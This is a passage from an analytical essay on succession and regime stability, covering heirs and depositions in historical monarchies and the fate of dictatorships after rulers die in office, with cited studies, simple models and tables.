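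Wang also found that monarchs with at least one son were 50 percent less likely to be deposed in any given year than those without. For a king who otherwise faced a 4 percent risk each year, that would cut the risk over 15 years from 46 to 26 percent.

The test relies on the sex of a child being random. Among kings with exactly one child, those with a boy should be much like those with a girl. The comparison is less reliable when family sizes differ, because a king with one child has about an even chance of having a son and a king with five has about a 97 percent chance. Kings with five children may also have been healthier or ruled for longer. The estimate therefore depends on how well Wang accounted for family size and for when the children were born.

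Wang argues that sons helped a ruler stay in power mainly because he could appoint one as his successor. In the Chinese records, elites were less likely to depose an emperor who had a son as his heir apparent. This fits the theory that officials stay loyal if they expect the regime to outlast the ruler.

But a son could provoke a deposition if the elite did not want him to rule. Many English Protestants tolerated James II, a Catholic, because his heir was his Protestant daughter Mary. In June 1688 his wife gave birth to a son, who would be raised Catholic and displaced Mary as heir. By the end of the month, seven leading men had invited Mary's husband, William of Orange, to intervene with an army, and James fled in December.

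Marriage norms can't explain all the variation within China either. Tang emperors (618–907) also had many consorts, yet elites deposed five of the 12 who ruled in the late Tang. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* describes another of Wang's explanations, which he calls the "sovereign dilemma". A united elite could build a strong state, but it could also remove the emperor. Long-reigning emperors often ruled weak states, so some may have been safe because their nobles and officials were too divided to overthrow them.

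### Choosing one son

Wang found that having many sons protected rulers, which seems to contradict the view that polygamy created more rivals. Both can be right if the effect of extra sons depends on whether the ruler or custom singles one out as heir.

Suppose a kingdom has a 50 percent chance of a succession crisis if no son survives and no chance if exactly one does. If two or more survive, the chance is 5 percent when everyone accepts one of them as heir and 40 percent when no heir has been singled out. Weighting these invented figures by the survival chances above gives the overall risk.

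| Sons | Crisis risk with an accepted heir | Crisis risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 23% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |
| 7 | 5% | 38% |

Each extra son reduces the risk of a succession crisis if the ruler has an accepted heir. If he has none, a second son reduces the risk slightly, but further sons increase it.

Smith compares dynasties across Eurasia and finds that rulers in those with father-to-son succession reigned for just over 15 years on average, compared with about 6 years in other dynasties. Sons took the throne younger, which explains part of the gap. Smith notes that sons usually succeeded their fathers in the early Caliphate, but uncertainty over which son should rule led to chaotic successions and sometimes civil war.

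Chinese emperors did not have to choose their eldest son as heir. First-born sons succeeded only 45 percent of the emperors who relied on hereditary rule, according to Broadstreet, which suggests that the younger sons who took the throne were probably more competent. Some surely were, but an emperor could also prefer the son of a favourite concubine, and a powerful faction might want a boy it could control.

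The freedom to choose among sons made the succession harder to settle. The Kangxi Emperor named his son Yinreng, then a small child, as heir in the 1670s. He removed Yinreng in 1708, restored him in 1709 and removed him again in 1712. Kangxi had about twenty adult sons, and several of them built up factions at court. When he died in 1722, one of his sons became the Yongzheng Emperor amid rumours that he had tampered with his father's will. Yongzheng later imprisoned some of his brothers.

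The Yongzheng Emperor changed the way emperors named an heir. He secretly wrote down his choice and had the document sealed in a box behind a plaque in the palace, where officials would open it after his death. The elite knew that there was an heir but not who he was, so nobody could form a faction around him while the emperor lived. When officials opened the box in 1735, Yongzheng's chosen son became the Qianlong Emperor without a war.

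The method still required sons to choose from. The Xianfeng Emperor had only one surviving son when he died in 1861. That son died at 18 without children, and the cousin who replaced him had none either.

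## Monarchies that left the throne open to contest

In ancient Rome, Mamluk Egypt, the early Ottoman Empire and Mughal India, no settled rule determined the heir, and a man who wanted the throne usually needed soldiers. Some of these monarchies changed rulers every few years. Others had reigns almost as long as those of European kings under primogeniture, or longer, probably because only members of the ruling family could compete.

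### Roman emperors and their soldiers

Of the 69 Roman emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in AD 395, 43 died violently, counting suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, made this count while studying emperors' reigns much as engineers study how long machine parts last before they fail. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed his data and found that assassins killed almost 40 percent of the emperors. Reigns averaged seven years before AD 284 and eleven afterwards. These figures imply between 3.6 and 5.7 assassinations per 100 ruler-years, at least three times Eisner's figure for European monarchs in the eleventh century.

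The danger was greatest at the start. For the first 13 years of a reign, Ramos and colleagues estimate the chance that an emperor has escaped a violent death for $x$ years as

$$S(x) = 0.248 + 0.752 \times \left(\frac{x}{0.5}\right)^{-0.382}$$

where 0.248 is the share of emperors who would never have died violently, however long they lived. By this formula, about 17 percent died violently in their first year and 44 percent within five years. An emperor who had lasted 12 years had less than a 2 percent chance of a violent death in the next. The formula only starts at six months, so it can't describe rulers like Pertinax, whom the Praetorian Guard killed in AD 193 after less than three months.

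Emperors may have become safer as they replaced officers they distrusted with loyal ones. But the average risk would have fallen even if no emperor's position improved, because the weakest emperors lost power first, leaving the strongest in the sample.

Ramos and colleagues find that an emperor's risk of violent death jumps suddenly after 13 years of rule, then declines again. The jump may well be due to chance, because they chose the 13-year mark as the best fit to the data, and only a handful of emperors, such as Nero, died violently after ruling longer than that.

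The army mattered because the Roman emperor ruled as its commander, and no law stopped it from acclaiming somebody else. The Praetorian Guard, which protected him in Rome, could also kill him. The legions were stationed on distant frontiers under generals he rarely saw. New emperors paid the soldiers a large bonus, so they could profit from a change of ruler.

In AD 68 the Guard's commander promised his men such a bonus in the name of Galba, who then refused to pay it. The following January, Galba adopted a young aristocrat as his heir, passing over his ally Otho, who had expected to be chosen. Otho won over the Guard, which killed Galba and his heir five days after the adoption and made Otho emperor. The legions on the Rhine had already acclaimed a third emperor, Vitellius, and the eastern legions replaced him with a fourth, Vespasian, before the end of the year.

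A Roman general whose troops proclaimed him emperor had little choice but to accept, because they might kill him if he refused and the reigning emperor would suspect him either way. The generals Aldo and Bruno had the same reason to strike first, but Rome had many more generals.

Roman emperors tried to settle the succession in advance. *Roman Emperors Did Plan for the Future of Their Dynasties* (Carvajal, 2026) reports a study by the historian Caillan Davenport, who found that most emperors thought strategically about their family's long-term future. But Roman succession mixed inheritance with election, and nobody ever wrote down the rules (King, 2017, *The Making of an Emperor*). An emperor's son had an advantage, but the legions could disregard it.

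Violent deaths were less common among the later emperors in Constantinople, who ruled until 1453. The figures from Ramos and colleagues imply that about 31 percent of these 106 emperors died violently. Many of the others were still overthrown, but usurpers often blinded an emperor or forced him into a monastery instead of killing him. Alexios III, for example, blinded his brother Isaac II and took the throne in 1195.

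### The Mamluks

The Mamluk Sultanate ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. Slave dealers brought its future commanders from the steppe or the Caucasus as boys. Buyers converted the boys to Islam, trained them as cavalry and freed them. The commanders' own sons could not in principle join this elite because they were born free, so a sultan's son had no better claim to the throne than any leading commander.

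The Mamluk sultanate had a weak hereditary component in practice, although Smith writes that it had none. Descendants of Sultan Qalawun held the title for most of the century after 1279, though commanders often ruled through them, and eight of his grandsons reigned between 1341 and 1361. Smith also writes that the sultanate suffered frequent coups.

Later commanders let a sultan's son take the title while they settled which of them should have it. Sultan Barsbay's son reigned for three months in 1438, Jaqmaq's for less than two in 1453 and Inal's for four in 1461. This was a crude answer to the coordination problem, since it gave the elite time to agree before anyone had to fight.

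The sultanate had roughly fifty reigns in 267 years, averaging a little over five years each. Its contests did sometimes bring very able men to power. Baybars helped defeat the Mongols at Ain Jalut in 1260 and joined in murdering the sultan on the way home. He then ruled for 17 years, during which he rebuilt the army and captured many of the Crusaders' strongholds.

### Ottoman brothers

In the early Ottoman Empire, only the sultan's male relatives could compete for the throne, and the contenders were usually his sons. Each son governed a province in Anatolia, where he gained experience and recruited followers. When the sultan died, the sons raced to the capital, and whoever got there first could seize the treasury and pay the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. A sultan could help his favourite by giving him a province close to the capital.

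A defeated brother remained dangerous as long as he lived. After the Central Asian conqueror Timur captured the Ottoman sultan Bayezid I in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought each other for eleven years. The law code of Mehmed II, who ruled from 1451 to 1481, therefore allowed whichever son gained the throne to kill his brothers for the sake of public order. Mehmed's own son Cem lost to his brother Bayezid II but escaped to the Knights of Rhodes, and Bayezid paid Christian rulers to keep him in custody until Cem died in 1495.

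The law shortened disputes but gave princes a stronger reason to fight, since a prince who lost or waited could expect to die. Some fought before their father died. In 1512 Selim I forced Bayezid II to abdicate, with the Janissaries' support, and then defeated and killed his brothers. Two sons of Suleiman I fought a battle in 1559 while he was still on the throne.

By the late sixteenth century Ottoman sultans sent only their eldest son to govern a province, which gave him an unbeatable advantage. The wars of succession stopped, but when Mehmed III became sultan in 1595 he still had nineteen brothers strangled, some of them small children.

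The Ottoman practice of killing a new sultan's brothers nearly ended the dynasty. When Mehmed III died in 1603, his successor, Ahmed I, was a childless thirteen-year-old. Ahmed let his brother Mustafa live, and when Ahmed died in 1617, leaving only young sons, the court put Mustafa on the throne. From then on, the oldest prince of the dynasty usually inherited. Princes no longer governed provinces. They were confined to the palace and could not father children there.

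The list of sultans allows a rough comparison of about two centuries on either side of the change.

| | 1413–1617 | 1617–1808 |
|---|---|---|
| Reigns | 12 | 16 |
| Ended by domestic opponents | 2 | 9 |
| Depositions per 100 years | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Mean reign | 17 years | 12 years |
| Wars between princes | At least 4 | 0 |

One of the two early depositions is debatable, because the young Mehmed II gave the throne back to his father in 1446 after the Janissaries rioted.

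Sultans who had killed their brothers were about as safe as European kings under primogeniture. After 1617 sultans were much easier to remove, because there was usually a replacement living in the palace. Ibrahim had no living male relatives when he became sultan in 1640, and the elite tolerated his erratic rule until 1648. By then he had several sons, and the elite deposed him in favour of one who was six years old. In 1808 Mustafa IV tried to make himself irreplaceable by ordering the deaths of the only two other princes. His men killed one, but the other, his brother Mahmud, escaped over the palace roof and became sultan the same day.

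Seniority was probably not the only cause. The Janissaries had become a powerful interest group in the capital, and they killed Osman II in 1622 partly because they feared he planned to replace them. Sultans might have faced more revolts after 1617 under any succession rule.

The change also produced less experienced sultans. Suleiman II had spent nearly forty years in confinement when he took the throne in 1687. By then chief ministers did much of the governing, so his inexperience mattered less than it would have in 1450. The earlier contests had not always produced good sultans either. Selim II won the battle of 1559 with his father's help, and as sultan he left most of the governing to his chief minister.

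### The Mughal war of 1657–59

In September 1657 the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan fell seriously ill and stopped appearing in public. He had four adult sons by the same wife. He favoured the eldest, Dara Shukoh, who was with him at court, but Mughal custom gave an eldest son no priority. The other three had their own armies and governed large provinces: Shuja in Bengal, Aurangzeb in the Deccan and Murad in Gujarat.

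Shah Jahan soon began to recover, but his younger sons suspected that he was dead and that Dara was hiding it. Shuja and Murad each proclaimed himself emperor. Aurangzeb did not, and offered Murad a share of the empire in return for his help. Dara sent part of his army east, where it defeated Shuja in February 1658. That force had not returned when Aurangzeb and Murad beat Dara outside Agra a few months later.

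Aurangzeb imprisoned his father, Shah Jahan, in Agra and then arrested Murad. In 1659 he defeated Shuja, defeated Dara a second time and had Dara executed. Shuja fled to Arakan, in what is now Myanmar, and died there. Murad was executed in 1661. Shah Jahan remained a prisoner until he died in 1666.

The war broke out even though Shah Jahan was still alive and had a clear favourite. His sons knew they would probably be killed if they lost, since he had ordered the deaths of a brother and several other male relatives when he took the throne in 1628. A younger son's chance of ruling if he waited ($q$ in the earlier inequality) was close to zero, so even poor odds in a war were better.

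Yet the system produced long reigns. The dynasty had six emperors in the 181 years from 1526 to 1707, or one about every 30 years, even though an Afghan rival drove it out of India for 15 of those years. Aurangzeb ruled for 49 years and brought the empire to its greatest extent. After his death, succession contests became much more frequent, and nobles began to choose the winners. In 1719 alone, four men held the title of emperor.

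### Why contests spread across Asia

Smith collected data on more than 300 dynasties between 1000 and 1799 to explain why father-to-son succession lasted in some places and disappeared in others. Rulers with that custom reigned more than twice as long as others, but it did not spread everywhere. In 1000 it was common in India and East Asia but not in Europe. By 1800 it dominated Europe and had recovered in East Asia, but India had largely lost it.

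His explanation is the cavalry of Inner Asia, the steppe and dry country from the Black Sea to the edge of China proper. Mounted armies could strike deep into farming regions, and the plunder from each victory attracted more followers. But followers with horses could also leave easily, so a leader who stopped winning soon lost his army. Such an army needed a proven adult commander and could not wait for a child to grow up, and steppe custom let brothers, uncles and cousins compete for the position. When these armies conquered China, northern India or the Middle East, they brought this custom with them.

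To test the argument, Smith first scores each dynasty in each century from 0 to 2 by how much it relied on this kind of cavalry. Each additional point lowers the probability of father-to-son succession by about 30 percentage points, after adjusting for region and century. He then counts battles involving such cavalry within 250 kilometres of a dynasty's borders. Where there were none, dynasties with father-to-son succession were less likely than others to fall to a conqueror without father-to-son succession. They lost this advantage as the number of such battles rose.

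India also fits this pattern. Average reigns in the north began to shorten around 1150, as Inner Asian dynasties expanded there. The Bahmani Sultanate, which broke away from Delhi in the fourteenth century, could not get enough Inner Asian horsemen and came to rely on local troops. After a period of fighting within the royal family, it adopted succession by the eldest son.

Smith's argument is weakest on ability, which he doesn't measure. He shows that cavalry and contested succession went together, but not that the winners were better generals than the eldest sons would have been. Contested succession could also have led to the reliance on cavalry, since a sultan who feared his relatives had good reason to buy foreign soldiers. To address this, Smith uses a dynasty's distance from Inner Asia to predict its reliance on cavalry, and the result holds. But distance is an imperfect test, because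 Western Europe was far from the steppe and also had the Church's marriage rules, which favoured primogeniture.

Rulers who depended on cavalry reigned about as long as other rulers without father-to-son succession. Smith claims that steppe armies could export a violent custom, while most dynasties with similar troubles lacked the military strength to do so.

### Slave soldiers and feudal lords

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, explain part of this pattern differently. They found that Christian kings in Western Europe and Muslim rulers stayed in power for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that the Christian kings increasingly outlasted the Muslim rulers after that. They attribute the gap to how rulers raised their armies. European kings relied on lords who held their own land and could bargain with them, while many sultans bought enslaved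 soldiers (mamluks), which left local notables with little influence.

Reigns may have been shorter simply because rulers were older, so the online appendix for *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* also compares how often rulers were deposed, using a sample of 1,574. The table gives the probability of deposition in Western Europe minus that in the Islamic world.

| Century | Difference in percentage points |
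|---|---|
| 8th | +14 |
| 9th | +10 |
| 10th | −27 |
| 11th | −14 |
| 12th | −21 |
| 13th | −18 |
| 14th | −21 |
| 15th | −35 |

European rulers were more likely to be deposed until about 900 and less likely afterwards. The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 16 points. The table also counts foreign conquest as deposition, so some of the gap may reflect invasions, such as the Mongol invasions, rather than power struggles at court.

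The appendix explains the effect of land with a simple model. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the country's income that soldiers keep whatever the ruler does, and $\pi$ the chance that a revolt succeeds. If they revolt and win, they take everything, and if they lose, they get nothing. They revolt if

$$\pi > \gamma$$

If a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, mamluks who own nothing will revolt, but lords who hold 40 percent of the income will not. The ruler could buy off the mamluks by sharing his income equally with them, but the army is so large that his own share would be tiny, so he prefers to risk a revolt. For the same reason, a ruler who cares only about the present would never give land to his soldiers voluntarily.

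The model keeps $\pi$ the same for both kinds of army, although lords with castles and followers may have found it easier to rebel than palace soldiers. It also leaves out succession. Mamluks without land might still support a ruler whose heir they trusted to pay them.

Blaydes and Chaney also report that reigns in Japan began to lengthen around 1142, roughly when feudalism emerged. This is weak support, because a Japanese series that starts in 300 must consist of emperors, who had little power once the shoguns took over. Smith doubts that feudalism was the key, since father-to-son succession also flourished in China under a bureaucratic government. His explanation and theirs overlap, because many mamluks were Inner Asian horsemen and the same regimes count as evidence for both.

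### A predictable heir or an able one

In 364 the Roman emperor Valentinian was looking for a co-emperor. According to *The Emperor in the Byzantine World*, the general Dagalaifus told him to choose his brother if he loved his family, but somebody else if he loved the state. Valentinian was furious and chose his brother, Valens. Valens never turned against him, but in 378 he led his army against the Goths at Adrianople and died there with most of his men.

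The first argument for an open contest is that it can select an abler ruler. In Ottinger and Voigtländer's data, each standard deviation of ability in a ruler brought 16 percent more territory. If four brothers varied in ability as widely as rulers in general, the ablest would on average be about one standard deviation abler than the eldest. Real brothers probably differed less, and the ablest did not always win, but even half of that gain in territory would be large for a state at war.

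The prospect of a contest also changed how princes lived. To survive, an Ottoman or Mughal prince had to govern a province, command troops and win over powerful men. Groups outside the court could gain influence by supporting him, and the winner took the throne with a tested following. Unlike a child king, he needed no regent. Once he had killed his brothers, few people could challenge him, which may be why early Ottoman sultans were so secure.

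These benefits depended on the winner ruling for a long time. If an able ruler raised the state's income by 10 percent, a 17-year reign would repay a war that cost 1.7 years' income, but a six-year reign would repay only 0.6 of a year's income. Mamluk and Roman reigns were often short because any successful commander could start the next contest. The Ottomans and Mughals limited the competition to one family, so a general who wanted power normally had to back a prince.

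Even a closed contest tested only some of the skills a ruler needed. Aurangzeb was a better general than Dara and more patient than Murad, but nobody could tell from either quality how he would tax peasants or treat other religions. Chance, such as where each prince was when his father died, also mattered. The two empires are also famous because they survived their contests. The Delhi Sultanate broke apart during its own contests, and fighting among Kublai Khan's descendants helped the Ming drive the Mongols out of China.

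Rome provides the best evidence that a predictable heir could also be an effective ruler. Gray and Smith (2023), in *Lineage or Legions*, studied emperors over 1,230 years and found that close relatives of the previous emperor ruled longer, with more security and less unrest. They argue that a relative inherited his predecessor's network of allies along with the throne, so he could govern better than a more talented outsider who had to build one. The finding on reign length is fairly secure, since Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer.

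The good results are harder to interpret. An emperor was more likely to leave the throne to a relative when the empire was calm, while a defeat or a mutiny gave outsiders a chance to seize it, so relatives may have inherited better conditions than usurpers did. Rome's most admired run of emperors, from Trajan to Marcus Aurelius, also came to power by adoption, because none of their predecessors left a living son. Marcus Aurelius had a son, Commodus, who succeeded him in 180. Conspirators murdered Commodus on the last day of 192, and Pertinax, the experienced general who replaced him, was dead by the end of March 193.

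## What happened when modern dictators died in office

Since the Second World War, few dictatorships have collapsed when their ruler died of natural causes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. In *When Dictators Die*, they argue that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not create an opportunity for regime change.

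*What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the study's summary in Good Authority, presents Uzbekistan as a fairly typical case. Islam Karimov had ruled since independence in 1991, and rumours in 2016 that he was gravely ill set off speculation about the country's future. He died on 2 September. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. Two months later the political system was intact.

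### Seventy-nine deaths

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz checked whether the same group still governed under the same rules after each death. They compared these cases with those in which autocrats left power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
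| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Share of fallen regimes that gave way to another dictatorship | 70% | 54% |

Of the 79 regimes, 69 survived through the following year. Seven of the other ten gave way to a new dictatorship and three to a democracy.

An earlier article on the same research, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy* (2015), put the survival rate at 92 percent, which would mean about six collapses instead of ten. The 87 percent figure requires the regime to last through the year after the death. The article gives no time limit for the 92 percent figure, saying only that the regime "persists after the autocrat's death". Perhaps that figure counts every regime that survived the handover itself, including four that fell within the next year or so. The lists of deaths may also differ, since both contain 79 cases but the earlier one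 runs to 2014 and the later one stops in 2012. The 87 percent figure is better to use because its definition is clear.

Ten collapses in 79 deaths is a failure rate of about 13 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 22 percent. This range is probably too narrow, because it treats the deaths as independent. North Korea, for example, lost rulers in 1994 and 2011, and the second handover was more likely to succeed because the regime had already managed one.

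A regime can also survive a violent succession. When Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died in February 2005 after 38 years in power, the army installed his son Faure. Protests followed, and a United Nations mission estimated that 400 to 500 people died in the violence around the election that April. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list Togo among the regimes that endured.

### Why the elite usually agreed

Unlike a coup or a mass uprising, a ruler's natural death is not a sign that powerful people or large crowds wanted the ruler gone. According to Michigan State University's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz infer that a dictator who dies in office leaves behind people who are content with the regime and the privileges it gives them. They can keep those privileges only if they agree on a successor quickly.

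In *A very grim portrait*, an interview with the journalist Margarita Lyutova (2023), Erica Frantz said that if the elite can't agree and the regime collapses, its members are unlikely to have jobs under the next one, particularly where power was highly personal. Officials in a personalist dictatorship may therefore have the most to lose from a break-up, which would give them a reason to hold the regime together after the dictator dies.

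Long rule may also reduce the fear that could lead generals like Aldo and Bruno to attack each other. Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, versus seven for those who left in other ways, which gave their subordinates time to learn who commanded what and whom the others would accept.

The elite did not always agree on a successor. President Lansana Conté of Guinea died in December 2008, and within hours army officers announced that they had taken power. Conté's troops had fired on protesters in 2007. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that recent protests or coups made instability after a death more likely, perhaps because people who have organised one protest find it easier to organise another.

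They also describe a slower kind of failure. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the first president of Ivory Coast, died in 1993. His successor kept the regime in place, but nationalist politics spread as politicians competed for support, and civil war broke out nine years later. A study that covers only the first five years after a ruler's death would count this succession as a success. A ten-year limit would capture the war, but it would also attribute some wars to deaths that had little to do with them, because more time passes in which other causes could contribute.

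### Rulers who outlasted their rivals

The 13 percent figure may be misleading because rulers who die naturally in office tend to have loyal supporters. Coups and revolts tend to remove rulers whose elites are divided, so few of them appear in a list of natural deaths.

Suppose there are 100 dictatorships, 50 fragile and 50 solid. Rivals remove most rulers of the fragile regimes before they die naturally. When a ruler dies in office, the chance that the regime collapses is 50 percent if it is fragile and 5 percent if it is solid.

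| | Fragile | Solid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rivals remove the ruler | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ruler dies in office | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Regime collapses after the death | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A researcher would find seven collapses among the 50 natural deaths, a rate of 14 percent. If all 100 rulers had died naturally, about 27 regimes would have collapsed. The 14 percent rate applies to a minister whose ruler is on his deathbed, because the regime has already lasted that long, but someone deciding whether to set up a dictatorship can't use it, because he doesn't yet know whether the ruler will stay in power until a natural death.

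A list of natural deaths also leaves out rulers, such as the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos, who may have lost power because others expected them to die soon.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, give some evidence of how rulers keep power until they die naturally. In regimes with long-serving leaders, repression generally increased towards the end of a leader's tenure, and it increased most where he died in office. They conclude that the elite in these regimes agreed on the use of force. In some cases, though, they inferred this agreement from the absence of visible discontent, which is weak evidence because people in a repressive state have good reason to hide it. Conté held on to power by force until he died, and his regime still fell to a coup.

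### What to compare a death with

Comparing natural deaths with other exits can't show that a ruler's death is safe for the regime. The other exits include coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, many of which brought down the ruler and the regime together. The survival rates of 87 percent after natural deaths and 43 percent after other exits show only that, as expected, a regime is safer when its ruler dies than when someone overthrows him.

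The comparison of coups is nearly circular. A coup is one way autocrats lose power, so a year in which a coup removed the ruler presumably counts as a year with a coup. The 32 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about what happens after a ruler has gone.

A better test would compare how often regimes collapse in the year a ruler dies with how often they collapse in years when the ruler stays in power. A 13 percent failure rate around a death is alarming if only 2 percent of similar regimes collapse in an ordinary year, but if 10 percent do, the death made little difference.

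The published percentages allow a rough check. If they refer to all 79 cases, 69 regimes were intact at the end of the year after the death and 60 were intact five years after it. The first period covers at most two years and the second covers four, so the yearly risks of collapse are about

$$1-\left(\frac{69}{79}\right)^{1/2} \approx 6.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\left(\frac{60}{69}\right)^{1/4} \approx 3.4\%$$

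By this estimate, the risk was about twice as high around the death as in the following years. Only ten regimes collapsed in the first period and nine in the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The risk would also have fallen over time if the weakest regimes collapsed first. Still, the figures are compatible with a real increase in danger that most regimes survived.

Jones and Olken made the comparison with ordinary years more carefully. Of the 105 leaders in their data who died in office, 65 died of natural causes, 12 in accidents and 28 by assassination. For each natural or accidental death with enough data, they measured how much the country changed between the years before and the years after, and ranked this change among the changes around other dates in the same country's history. If deaths had no effect, the ranks should be spread evenly, so a surplus near the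 top and bottom would be evidence that deaths mattered.

Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in civil or foreign wars, but they warn that their sample may be too small to reveal an effect because wars are so rare. Suppose a civil war begins in 2 percent of ordinary years. Among 57 deaths, one would expect about one war if deaths had no effect and about three if they tripled the risk. But even with no effect, three or more wars would occur by chance about one time in nine, so a researcher who counted three couldn't tell whether the deaths had raised the risk.

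They did find a clear effect on economic growth. An autocrat one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent after his death in 1976, although the Communist Party remained in power. A dictator's death may therefore matter a great deal to the population even if the regime survives.

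On average, growth rose slightly after autocrats died, which suggests that most of these deaths did not lead to years of turmoil. The growth test can't rule out short crises, because Jones and Olken deliberately left out the year of each death.

### When somebody kills the ruler

Assassinations need a different comparison, because the trouble that prompts an assassination may also bring down a regime. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) therefore compares successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones. Leaders in both groups had enemies determined to kill them, and whether an attempt succeeded was largely a matter of luck.

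Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the next year if an assassination attempt killed their autocrat than if he survived, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?*. Successful attempts also intensified small conflicts, though they may have shortened large ones. The loss of an autocrat can therefore change a country's institutions. The effect may be easier to see here because the comparison isn't limited to rulers who outlasted their enemies.

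The political scientist Bridget Coggins, writing for Political Violence at a Glance, counted 30 leaders between 1875 and 2004 who died in irregular changes of leadership. Six of their countries had a civil war in the same year or the next, and three collapsed politically. Some of those wars may have begun before the leader died, so these cases don't establish whether the deaths caused the wars or the reverse.

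### Hereditary rulers

Coggins found 154 leaders of all kinds who died in office in those years. Only 12 of them led countries with hereditary succession. Eleven of the 12 died naturally, and an assassin killed the other, Nasser al-Din Shah of Iran, in 1896. No civil war broke out in any of the 12 countries in the year of the death or the year after, and no regime collapsed. In Afghanistan a foreign government imposed the next ruler, but the other 11 transfers of power were regular.

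This is a good record, but 12 cases can't establish that the risk was low. If each death had a probability $r$ of leading to civil war, the chance of seeing no war after 12 deaths would be $(1-r)^{12}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record does not rule out:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 22\%$$

The true risk could therefore have been as high as one war in every four or five deaths.

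The successors did much worse than the regimes. Half of them eventually lost power irregularly, usually because somebody overthrew them. Coggins notes that this often happened long after they took office, so the succession can't be blamed for every overthrow. The share is also very uncertain because the sample is only 12, which gives a 95 percent interval from about a quarter to three quarters. But a smooth handover clearly didn't guarantee that the new ruler would die in office.

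### Personalist dictators and long rule

Regimes built around one man were the most likely to collapse. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or a military that could manage the succession, fell when the ruler died. The figure for institutionalised dictatorships was 6 percent.

If these two groups include all 79 cases and the one-year limit applies to both, the published percentages can only mean that seven of 32 personalised regimes and three of 47 institutionalised ones collapsed. If regime type made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The finding is plausible because it fits the theory of the coordination problem, but moving one or two cases between the groups would weaken it considerably.

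Even so, nearly four in five personalised regimes survived their leader's death. Frantz told Lyutova that successors in these regimes often face more challenges than the original leader did. The personal ties and fear that made the old ruler secure do not pass to the new one with the office.

The 2022 study covers rulers who had been in power for at least 20 years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used data on 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes from 1992 to 2019, excluding monarchies. They recorded whoever actually held power, whatever their title, so Vladimir Putin counts as Russia's leader even from 2008 to 2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president.

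| | All leaders with 20 or more years in power | Personalist leaders with 20 or more years | The same, aged 65 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in office | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Lost power in a revolt | 24% | 20% | – |
| Democracy within a year of any exit | 24% | 20% | 8% |

Only 10 percent of the long-serving leaders fell to coups. As with Roman emperors, this may be partly because the weakest rulers had already lost power. Age also matters, because a ruler of 75 is much more likely to die in any given year than one of 45. Death would therefore account for a larger share of exits among older leaders even if their rivals were just as dangerous.

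The last row covers every kind of exit, including revolts, so it doesn't show what happens after a death. The study also found that in the year after a long-serving leader left for any reason, the old regime was still in place in 45 percent of cases and a new dictatorship had replaced it in 31 percent. This is consistent with the 87 percent survival rate after natural deaths, because many of these leaders left in revolts or civil wars that also ended their regimes.

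Democracy was also less likely after long rule. It followed 48 percent of exits by leaders with less than 20 years in power, twice the rate for longer-serving ones. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think long-serving rulers weaken the parties, courts and civic groups that a democracy would need. Such rulers may also have lasted because those institutions were already weak. Still, repression tended to ease in the five years after an exit, most of all after a long-serving personalist ruler left.

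### Deaths since 2012

Several autocrats have died since the 2016 study's data end. The table lists prominent cases rather than every death.

| Ruler | Death | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Chávez, Venezuela | Cancer, 2013 | Nicolás Maduro narrowly won an election and the ruling party kept power |
| Abdullah, Saudi Arabia | Illness, 2015 | His half-brother Salman became king |
| Islam Karimov, Uzbekistan | Stroke, 2016 | The prime minister took over |
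| Qaboos, Oman | Illness, 2020 | His cousin Haitham became sultan |
| Pierre Nkurunziza, Burundi | Reported heart attack, 2020 | The president-elect, from the same party, took office early |
| John Magufuli, Tanzania | Reported heart condition, 2021 | The vice-president took over and the ruling party kept power |
| Idriss Déby, Chad | Killed near the front against rebels, 2021 | The army suspended the constitution and installed his son |
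| Nguyen Phu Trong, Vietnam | Illness, 2024 | The party chose To Lam as general secretary |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran | Killed in American and Israeli air strikes, 2026 | A clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba |

All seven regimes whose rulers died of illness survived through the following year. This fits the earlier data but adds little to them, because if 13 percent of regimes collapsed after such a death, there would still be a nearly 40 percent chance of no collapses in seven cases.

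Regime survival is a lenient test of a succession, as the case of Chad shows. Under the constitution, the head of the National Assembly should have become interim president, but the army ignored this and dissolved the assembly. The regime still counts as having survived because the same family and officers continued to rule, even though the takeover looked much like a coup.

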